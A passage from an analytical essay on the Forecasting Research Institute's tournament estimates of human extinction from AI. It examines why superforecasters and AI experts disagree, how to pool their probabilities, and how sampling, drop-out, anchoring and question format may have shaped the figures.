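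Alexander's reasoning risks being circular. He gave the superforecasters less weight because their arguments looked weak to him, but he already thought the danger was large. A sceptic could dismiss the experts in the same way. Alexander wasn't really deferring to the experts either, since their 3% is far below his 20%. People who reject the superforecasters' figure often rely on their own reasoning about AI more than on the tournament's experts.

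### Favour neither

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for ignoring both figures, at least in public policy:

1. Governments should rely on a probability only if it rests on past cases, on a theory that people have good reason to trust, or on the forecaster's record with similar questions.
2. Extinction from AI has no close past cases, and nobody has a trustworthy theory of it.
3. Nobody has a record on similar questions, and skill at other questions doesn't carry over. *(Opponents reject this step.)*
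4. So neither group's figure should guide policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids to show what a well-founded estimate looks like. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often an enormous one will occur even though nobody has seen it happen. Some researchers have tried something comparable for AI by estimating how much computing the human brain does and assuming that a human-level AI would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor think these assumptions are far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate, and they point out that even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

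They argue that a forecaster without past cases or a theory can only guess. They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, and they treat the spread of its answers as evidence for their view. The middle half of the AI experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons contained much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, and little quantitative modelling.

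Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can hide a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

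Those enormous numbers come mostly from the set-up. The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and because they answer different questions, luck affects their scores far more than that difference does. If they answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. The difference between 3% and 0.38% would be even easier to detect. Out of 300 independent events, about nine should happen if each has a 3% chance, and about one if each has a 0.38% chance. But it would be hard to find 300 events similar enough to extinction from AI for the result to be informative. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a much bigger problem for the tournament than the low probabilities.

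Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule has an unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0%, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range. But the rule is proper, which means she can expect the best score by reporting the average of the probabilities she thinks possible. If she is torn equally between 0.01% and 1%, she should report about 0.5%. FRI also didn't pay participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts about 2100, so the penalty can't have raised those forecasts much.

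Research on long-range forecasting gives the sceptics more support. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser studied old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and he usually had no simple forecasting method to compare them with. In *Is it so much to ask*, Michael Dickens looked for a reliable pooled forecast of existential risk and didn't find one, though he considered the tournament the most rigorous attempt. He also cited an analysis of Metaculus in which forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked.

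Even researchers who hope to show that long-range forecasting can work have kept their aims modest. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looked for any topics on which forecasters had "a sporting chance", using questions that Tetlock had asked them in 1988 and 1997. It covered only things that change slowly, so even a good result would be hard to apply to AI, which has changed much faster.

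The tournament's organizers make similar admissions. When FRI published the AI forecasts, it warned that there is limited evidence that superforecasters are accurate on technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also rejected the common assumption that the truth must lie between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

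Karger still argues for using the figures, because anyone who makes a decision about AI already relies on some estimate of the danger, usually without stating it. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its control. Publishing the numbers at least lets people say where they disagree. He suggests testing a decision against both groups' figures. If the best choice is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, it doesn't matter much which group is right. If the best choice changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in it.

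Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private companies. They are concerned about governments that impose burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, and have to justify those burdens to the public. A number that nobody can explain is a poor justification. But a government that refuses to use such a number still has to decide whether to act, and needs some other way to judge how serious the danger is.

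### What the disagreement turns on

The three positions differ partly over standards of evidence, which no experiment will settle, but they also depend on facts that people can investigate.

The participants may not have been typical of their groups. If the tournament attracted unusually worried AI experts, their 3% estimate overstates what the field believes. Karger saw reason to suspect the opposite, since the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others felt the same, a full sample of superforecasters would have given an even lower estimate.

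It also matters whether the two groups understood each other. McCluskey said he couldn't get sceptical superforecasters to look closely enough at recent progress in AI to see why he disagreed with them. If that was typical, their estimates may be low because they never properly considered the arguments for higher ones. Their disagreement is much harder to dismiss if they understood the experts' case and still rejected it.

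The groups' accuracy on AI also matters. FRI has since scored the short-run questions, and a clear win for either group would weaken the other's claim to authority. In 2024, Karger expected a muddled result, though he thought the experts might do better on AI, where events were moving fastest.

Even if one group's short-run forecasts had been clearly more accurate, that would help only if accuracy over two or three years is evidence of accuracy over eighty. Defenders of the superforecasters rely on that assumption, as does anyone who uses the experts' short-run successes to support the experts' 3% estimate. Karger had doubts about it before the scores came in, because participants who were very worried about AI had given similar short-run forecasts to those who weren't.

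## Combining the two estimates into one number

Someone who can't decide which group to trust can combine the two groups' forecasts by *pooling*, which means using a fixed rule, such as an average, to turn several people's probabilities into one. For extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% give a pooled probability between 1% and 2% under the common rules.

The choice of rule matters much more for the numbers from FRI's 2023 follow-up, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI debated the risk for eight weeks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report final medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the "concerned" group. The arithmetic mean of the two is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. These numbers shouldn't be averaged with the tournament's, because the follow-up asked about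 existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and also a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years.

### Why pooling can help

The usual argument for averaging forecasts is that errors cancel. If 80 forecasters make independent errors of a typical size, some too high and some too low, their average will typically miss by only 1/√80 of that size, or about a ninth. On questions whose outcomes are known, pooled forecasts usually beat most of their individual contributors.

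Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel the errors that all the forecasters share. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ) times that of a single forecast. With ρ at 0.5, the average of 80 forecasters is slightly worse than the average of two independent ones, and recruiting thousands more would hardly help.

The members of each group in the tournament probably shared a good deal of error. Superforecasters have similar habits of reasoning and often know each other, and many AI experts have read the same arguments. Averaging 80 superforecasters removes each person's quirks but keeps any mistake they have in common, such as underestimating how quickly a new technology can change the world. The very wide range of forecasts within each group doesn't rule this out, because forecasts can differ widely and still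 all be too low.

Pooling across the two groups is therefore close to averaging two opinions. The errors shared within each group cancel only if one group's estimate is too high and the other's is too low.

The forecasters also have to be answering the same question, which identical wording doesn't guarantee. One sceptic in the follow-up raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came a century later. They then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that the economic definition of collapse implied the death of about 85% of humanity.

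### Three rules

The *median* is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of them. FRI mostly reports medians, which a few extreme answers can barely change. With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean.

The *arithmetic mean* adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

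(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

For the tournament, the odds are 0.0038 and 0.0309. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

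| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Follow-up: 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

Converting to odds is necessary because the geometric means of the probabilities themselves don't add up to 100%. For the follow-up, they would be 1.5% for catastrophe and 89% for no catastrophe, leaving 9% unaccounted for. Rosenberg and colleagues mention this advantage of odds when they use the rule to combine pairs of participants' probabilities, and they also argue that probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive".

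The arithmetic mean barely changes when a low forecast gets even lower. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the mean would still be 10%. That is a defect if the low forecaster knows something the other doesn't. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it one in a thousand. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says one in ten thousand instead. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.0% to 0.3%.

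Suppose two engineers inspect a balcony. One thinks it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other thinks the chance is one in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds is one in a million, which sounds safe. But anyone who can't tell which engineer is competent should stay off the balcony, and the arithmetic mean, 25%, is high enough to justify that. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a milder case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

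The geometric mean of odds is more consistent than the arithmetic mean when new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups in the follow-up learn of a discovery that is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each group should then multiply its odds of catastrophe by four. The geometric mean rises from 1.7% to 6.5%, whether the groups update before or after pooling. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only this rule and its weighted versions have that property. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 10% gives 31%, but updating each group first and then averaging gives 25%.

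That mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because a listener can remove it by changing the weights on the two groups. The concerned group thought the discovery about 1.6 times as likely as the sceptics did, so it has earned some extra trust. Shifting weight towards it in that proportion gives 31% by either method.

Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median on 69 geopolitical questions. Whether that result applies to AI depends on why the groups disagree. The geometric mean is suited to cases where each person holds a different piece of the evidence. The tournament's participants had months to share their evidence and still disagreed, which looks more like a conflict between two views of how the world works and so favours the arithmetic mean.

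Both means have one guarantee that doesn't depend on independent errors. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, where a score closer to zero is better, each does at least as well as the average of the two groups' scores, whatever happens:

| Follow-up forecast | Score if there is a catastrophe | Score if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% | −6.73 | −0.001 |
| Concerned, 20% | −1.61 | −0.223 |
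| *Average of those two scores* | −4.17 | −0.112 |
| Arithmetic mean, 10% | −2.30 | −0.106 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.7% | −4.07 | −0.017 |

Someone who pools the two groups' estimates can expect to do at least as well as someone who picks one group by tossing a coin, but will do worse than someone who picks the right group.

### Counting people or counting groups

Averaging the two medians counts each group as one forecast. Pooling the individual forecasts gives different answers, which depend on who was invited. Rosenberg and colleagues list all 22 final forecasts, so readers can calculate how much this matters. The highest forecast from a sceptic was 2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 2.4%, so the two groups didn't overlap.

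| Who is in the pool | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many sceptics | 1% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Equal numbers, as in the study | 2.2% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Twice as many concerned | 10% | 16% | 3.2% |

The first and last rows count each member of one group twice, as if twice as many people with those views had been invited. The median changes by a factor of ten between these two rows. It is normally the most stable of the three rules, but here it falls in the gap between two clusters, so adding a few people to either side moves it into that side's cluster.

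A median of the pooled forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts would lean towards the superforecasters' view, simply because they outnumbered the experts nearly three to one.

A single person's forecast can also distort the geometric mean of odds. One sceptic in the follow-up said that an early forecast, a thousand times lower than the final one, was a typing error. If nobody had corrected it, the pooled figure for all 22 people would have been 0.9% instead of 1.2%. The problem would be worse with the tournament's forecasts, because some superforecasters entered exactly zero, which would pull the geometric mean of everyone's odds down to 0% whatever the other participants thought. An analyst could replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the result would then depend on the number she chose.

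### A number almost nobody holds

The arithmetic mean is 10% or 12%, but only two of the follow-up's 22 participants ended with a forecast between 5% and 15%. The mean is misleading as a description of what people think because it suggests moderate worry, when most participants were either very worried or hardly worried at all.

The average of the two estimates can still be the right number for a decision. Suppose a minister thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Her probability of catastrophe is then half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. To compare the expected harm with the cost of prevention, she should multiply the size of the harm by 10%, even if everyone she consulted thinks that figure is wrong.

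She has to be careful about using the pooled number more than once, though. The pooled chance that the balcony collapses tonight is 25%, but it has about a 50% chance of lasting a month, because it will stay up every night if the second engineer is right. If she treated the 25% as an independent risk each night, she would conclude that the balcony had almost no chance of lasting that long. In the same way, a pooled 10% for AI does not reflect the possibility that later evidence will show which group was right. A minister who expects to learn more has a reason to hedge with measures she can strengthen or drop, such as training inspectors before deciding what they should enforce.

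Pooling can also serve as a political compromise. People who can't agree on the danger may accept a number in the middle because each side has had a say. The median has an advantage here because it discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes 20% can raise an arithmetic mean by claiming 90%, but this doesn't change the median if 20% was already above it. The weights in such a compromise should reflect who has a right to be heard, which may have little to do with who forecasts best.

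### When the choice changes a decision

Karger suggests testing a decision against both groups' figures, which amounts to finding the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. The choice of figure matters only if this threshold lies between the figures being considered.

Take an invented programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI this century. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and ignores future generations. The threshold is the cost of the programme divided by a tenth of that loss:

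| Cost of the programme | Threshold | Worthwhile at 0.38%, 1.1%, 1.7% or 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | At all four |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | At all four |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Only at 1.7% and 3% |
| $30 trillion | 3.75% | At none |

The government can fund the first two programmes and reject the last without deciding whom to believe. For the $10 trillion programme, which costs roughly a tenth of a year's world output, the decision depends even on which of the two means the government uses. A programme's effectiveness matters as much as the risk. If each programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, every threshold would be ten times higher and the $1 trillion programme would become the disputed one.

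Clancy's study of the returns to science is a real example, though it uses the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics, not AI. He compares ordinary scientific progress with a world where science pauses for one year. A year of science makes people in the future slightly richer and helps them live slightly longer. It also brings forward by a year the time when small groups can design viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

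He first counts only deaths, leaving out extinction. On that basis, faster science stops being worthwhile if the new danger kills an extra 0.13% to 0.15% of people each year. He estimates that the superforecasters' forecasts imply 0.0021% and the biosecurity experts' forecasts 0.0385%. Those differ by a factor of 18, but both are well below the threshold. In his preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

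Including extinction changes the result, because whether a pause is worthwhile then depends on how much future there is to lose. The implied risk is 0.00016% a year on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 0.023% on the experts', more than 140 times as much. In the same version of the model, a pause is worthwhile on the experts' forecasts if humanity's longer-term future is worth more than about 95 years of the present world's well-being. On the superforecasters' forecasts, that future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years. Many people would expect humanity to have at least another good century, so they would pause science if they relied on the experts' forecasts but not if they relied on the superforecasters'.

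Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right, partly because he suspects the experts are generally pessimistic. Participants who worried more about AI also worried more about unrelated dangers. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. But the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the risk of natural extinction, which suggests that pessimism explains differences between individuals better than the gap between the two groups.

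He also gives even odds that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, so a pause would come too late, and even odds that faster science would end the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He declines to turn this into an overall expected value because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience.

The calculation would be less reassuring than the 6% suggests. Leaving those last two possibilities aside, an arithmetic mean that gives the superforecasters three-quarters of the weight puts the risk of extinction at about 0.006% a year. That is 36 times the superforecasters' figure and about a quarter of the experts'. The two estimates are so far apart that the higher one largely determines the mean, even with only a quarter of the weight. In Clancy's formula, a pause would then be worthwhile if the future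 were worth more than roughly 500 years of present well-being.

For AI, some thresholds may be below both groups' figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the growth that very capable AI could bring against the risk of human extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if some risk of extinction remained. That preference can reverse if extra wealth keeps adding to well-being without limit, because the gains can then outweigh the loss of everyone's future. Whether to build such AI therefore depends heavily on what great wealth is worth, which neither group of forecasters was asked to estimate.

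Some sceptics in the follow-up also thought a low probability was enough to justify action. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". The groups' medians for AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. Only a few participants made these remarks, but they suggest that people on both sides could support the same safety measures if the measures were cheap enough. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and the risk needed to justify it could easily fall between 1% and 32%.

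## Whether the split reflects who was asked and how

The medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts may depend on who took part and how FRI asked the questions. Each median came from a few dozen people who were willing to spend a summer and autumn on the exercise, and who all answered the same set of questions. A different 30 AI experts might have produced a different median, and so might the same 30 if FRI had asked them for odds instead of percentages. A government that plans around either figure, or some average of the two, assumes that FRI found out what superforecasters and AI experts believe.

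### Thirty AI experts

FRI's full report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and nine on climate change. That makes 80 experts, so the tournament almost certainly had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some accounts reverse those numbers.

The published drop-out rates, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, confirm that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started the tournament, rather than the reverse. *Deep Analysis*, a language model's unverified comparison of the tournament's two papers, quotes a footnote in the 2025 journal article saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages. This would mean that 17 of 89 superforecasters and 41 of 80 experts dropped out, which matches the published rates and so supports the quoted numbers. Swapping the starting totals gives different rates.

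FRI's breakdown groups AI safety researchers with other AI researchers, so it doesn't show how many of the 32 worked on safety. Survey answers from the experts as a whole give a rough idea of their background. In the previous year, 44% had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. And 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

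Karger told Rodriguez and Harris the recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc". He said the experts had closer ties to effective altruism, and were perhaps younger, than people would expect from the word "expert". He would have preferred to sample from a defined list of, say, 2,000 people, so that readers knew which larger group the answers represented.

With only 30 AI experts answering, it wouldn't take much selection to change the result. The middle half of them gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, and the median was 3%. Suppose that 15 equally qualified sceptics, one for every two experts who answered, had turned FRI down, and that all of them would have said less than 0.25%. Including them would lower the median to about 0.25%, which is below the superforecasters' figure. Including 15 very worried people instead would raise it to about 12%.

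One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement suggested that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd thing for an expert with a busy job to do, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The forecaster Nuño Sempere commented on Dickens's *Is it so much to ask* that people who are more interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts of it. Both explanations are plausible. FRI could have tested the first by giving participants a standard personality questionnaire and checking whether openness predicted high forecasts within each group.

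### What drop-out may have done

More than half the experts left before the end, but FRI kept their forecasts. The tables of AI forecasts cover up to 88 superforecasters, although only 72 finished. They also cover 29 or 30 AI experts, although only 39 experts finished across all five fields. The published medians must therefore include people who left early.

The medians include forecasts from experts who dropped out, even those who quit in August, so drop-out distorts them less. But a good share of the forecasts behind the AI experts' median probably came from people who never went through the whole debate with the superforecasters. The eightfold gap therefore doesn't cleanly measure how far apart the groups were after four months of argument.

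Karger expected drop-out to have little effect on the final medians because, as he told Rodriguez and Harris, he thought the people who left would have changed their forecasts as little as those who stayed. This is a guess, since people might leave because their minds are made up or because they are busy. One participant who drifted away blamed the effort and a gradual loss of motivation.

Two anonymous reviewers also assessed FRI's working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, The Unjournal raised concerns in its summary of the evaluations about the choice of experts, possible bias from drop-out and participants' lack of training, and criticised the statistics, including the confidence intervals. It also noted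 that FRI's researchers had not replied in writing. Their journal article came with data for other researchers, but apparently no new analysis of drop-out.

The criticism of the confidence intervals matters because the intervals look reassuringly narrow. For the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. FRI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random group from the actual participants, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies. This captures chance variation among people like those who took part, but not how they differed from people who stayed away, because the data include only participants. Simple bootstrapping also treats the participants as independent, although teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months.

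### AI researchers outside the tournament

Other surveys of AI researchers generally don't give much lower figures than FRI's, which suggests that the AI experts FRI recruited weren't unusually worried. Karger says the experts' forecasts of extinction were roughly in line with earlier academic work.

AI Impacts has also surveyed thousands of authors from the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that about 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) In the tournament, more than half the AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and at least a quarter gave at least a 10% chance of extinction. The questions differ, but FRI's experts don't look like extreme outliers. However, such surveys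 have their own selection problem. One commenter pointed out that only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, and that worried people may be more likely to reply.

Field surveyed AI experts to study why they disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

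Most of them knew little about the safety ideas. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of an AI with almost any goal to also seek things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The better people knew the idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The pattern was stronger for *scalable oversight*, methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew that idea well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

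Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. That would fit Scott Alexander's suspicion on Astral Codex Ten that many people in the tournament were new to the arguments about AI extinction. He thought this might include some AI experts, if they worked on something like robot arms.

But knowing the vocabulary and being worried could be linked in several ways. People may read the research and become worried because the arguments are good. Or they may read it because they are already worried, while people who find the first few pages silly stop before they reach the technical terms. The correlation would look the same whether or not the worry was justified. People who know what a "trine" is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, which nobody takes as evidence for astrology, while people who know what a "reproduction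 number" is probably worry more than average about epidemics and may well be right to.

The link is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation could come from the AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample. Their agreement averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If the safety researchers were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%.

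The survey included a small experiment to test whether learning about the risk makes people more concerned. Each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading can't teach someone a field, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance causes scepticism.

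The most worried people in Field's sample knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest. A sceptic could use that to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. So even if the superforecasters were less worried than the AI experts because they had read less about AI safety, that would not show which group was wrong.

### Were the superforecasters typical?

Some participants doubted that everyone in the superforecaster group was a superforecaster. In comments under the essay on Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one. A teammate of theirs said that an existential catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world, and only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another participant remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which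 is impossible, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A third participant thought that FRI hadn't been very strict in choosing superforecasters.

These are anonymous recollections from people who each saw only a small part of the tournament, and people with a complaint are more likely to comment. Others remembered it more favorably, and one said the best discussions came in the later stages. Karger, who could read every team's conversations, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were "incredibly high quality" and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

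If ordinary people were included in the superforecaster group, they probably made the gap look smaller. The public was nearly as worried about AI as the experts were, so people who thought like the public would have raised the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring also gave lower figures than the rest. Poor screening may explain some strange answers, but it is unlikely to explain the low median.

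Disagreement from other people with good forecasting records is more awkward for the superforecasters. Alexander singled out Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, for its results in his annual prediction contest, and he also singled out Metaculus. A commenter under the announcement pointed out that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters, but admitted that this was a tiny sample from a community whose members influence each other.

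Metaculus allows a direct comparison, because one of its questions defines a global catastrophe in much the same way as FRI did. The figures are from summer 2022, when the tournament was under way:

| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Metaculus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2.13% | 6% | 12% |
| From any cause | 9% | 30% | 20% |

Metaculus users' estimates of AI risk fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe from any cause were higher than the experts'. If forecasting skill by itself led people to low estimates, skilled groups should agree much more closely than this.

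Astral Codex Ten suggests a likely reason for the difference: Metaculus is popular with people already worried about existential risk. The same may be true of Samotsvety. Their higher figures could therefore come from the kind of selection that critics suspect among the AI experts, so they can't show that the superforecasters' estimates are too low. But they weaken the argument for preferring the superforecasters because of their record, since someone who trusts people with good records must still choose between groups whose answers to this question differ by a factor of about three.

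### Estimates that participants had already seen

FRI gave everyone background reading with the question on AI, including seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four of the seven were exactly 5%. The others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, even when they have no good reason to. Psychologists call this anchoring, and The Unjournal's evaluation raised it as a possible problem with the tournament.

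One commenter suggested that the list of earlier estimates shown to participants explains the gap. On this view, the experts stayed near the 5% they were shown, while the superforecasters were better at ignoring it and noticed that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement. But a participant who put extinction from AI at 22% thought the list had lowered people's forecasts. They suspected that many participants took Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as the most alarming views a sensible person could hold, and didn't want to look even crazier.

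Both groups saw the same list, so its most obvious effect would have been to bring their answers closer together. To create a gap, the list would have had to influence the experts much more than the superforecasters. That is possible, and FRI could have measured it by hiding the list from a random half of each group.

Participants may also have borrowed a method along with the numbers. Carlsmith breaks the danger into steps and multiplies their probabilities. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their team had copied his approach with their own figures, and suspected that it tends to give answers of around 5% whatever the subject. People who can't picture a step clearly often give it a probability close to 50%. If an argument has six steps and each gets 60%, the product is 4.7%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 30% each it is 0.07%. Someone who is unsure about every step will therefore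 end up with a few per cent, and that result depends as much on the number of steps as on what they know about AI.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Most people rarely have to think about very small probabilities. Forecasters get plenty of practice with chances like 30% or 80%, but we would need tens of thousands of someone's 1-in-10,000 forecasts to check whether they are accurate. Asking for percentages may make things worse, because someone who means "hardly any chance" may well type 1%, the smallest whole number above zero, when the chance they have in mind is a thousand times lower.

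Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Karger says she called herself an optimist, said she would lean towards a low number, and then suggested about 15%.

FRI tested how much the way of asking matters in a survey of several hundred members of the public, whom it recruited through the online platform Prolific. They first gave their answers as percentages. FRI then went back to them with eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their true probabilities, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X":

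| Median probability by 2100 | As a percentage, no examples | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The figure for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would treat the first figure as an emergency and could ignore the second.

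It isn't clear which answer, if either, people believed. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case their answer depended on which examples FRI listed. They could have meant the same thing by their 2%, on a different scale.

FRI also changed two things at once, so the comparison can't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format had more effect. One commenter proposed separating them by showing some people tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for being killed by lightning, and others everyday probabilities written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. The first group should give lower answers if the examples have more effect, and the second group should if the format does.

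Examples can also improve a forecast. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second was close. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always push people towards lower numbers. However, the answer to this question was known and close to the example, while nobody knows which examples are the right comparisons for extinction from AI.

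At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI hadn't yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts mostly had settled views before the tournament and the superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The public were also much weaker forecasters. On the questions that have since resolved, the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

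But another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. An effect one-sixth the size of the public's, measured in factors of ten, would change a forecast by a factor of about nine, which is more than the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

The wording could explain the gap, however, only if asking for percentages misled the experts in particular, for instance because they were reluctant to type anything below 1%. If "1 in X" had simply divided everyone's figure by nine, the experts' figure would still be about eight times the superforecasters'.

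The experts' other answers count against the question format as an explanation for the split. They gave extinction from natural causes only a 0.004% chance, and the AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2030 only 0.02%, so they were evidently willing to write very small percentages when they thought a risk was very small. A different format might therefore have lowered both groups' figures for AI, perhaps by a lot, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap between them.

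## Why months of argument did not close the gap

After months of discussion, the tournament's two groups were about as far apart on AI as when they began. Aumann's agreement theorem implies that perfectly rational people in the same position would have ended up with the same forecast, so the participants must have failed to meet at least one of its conditions.

### What theory predicts

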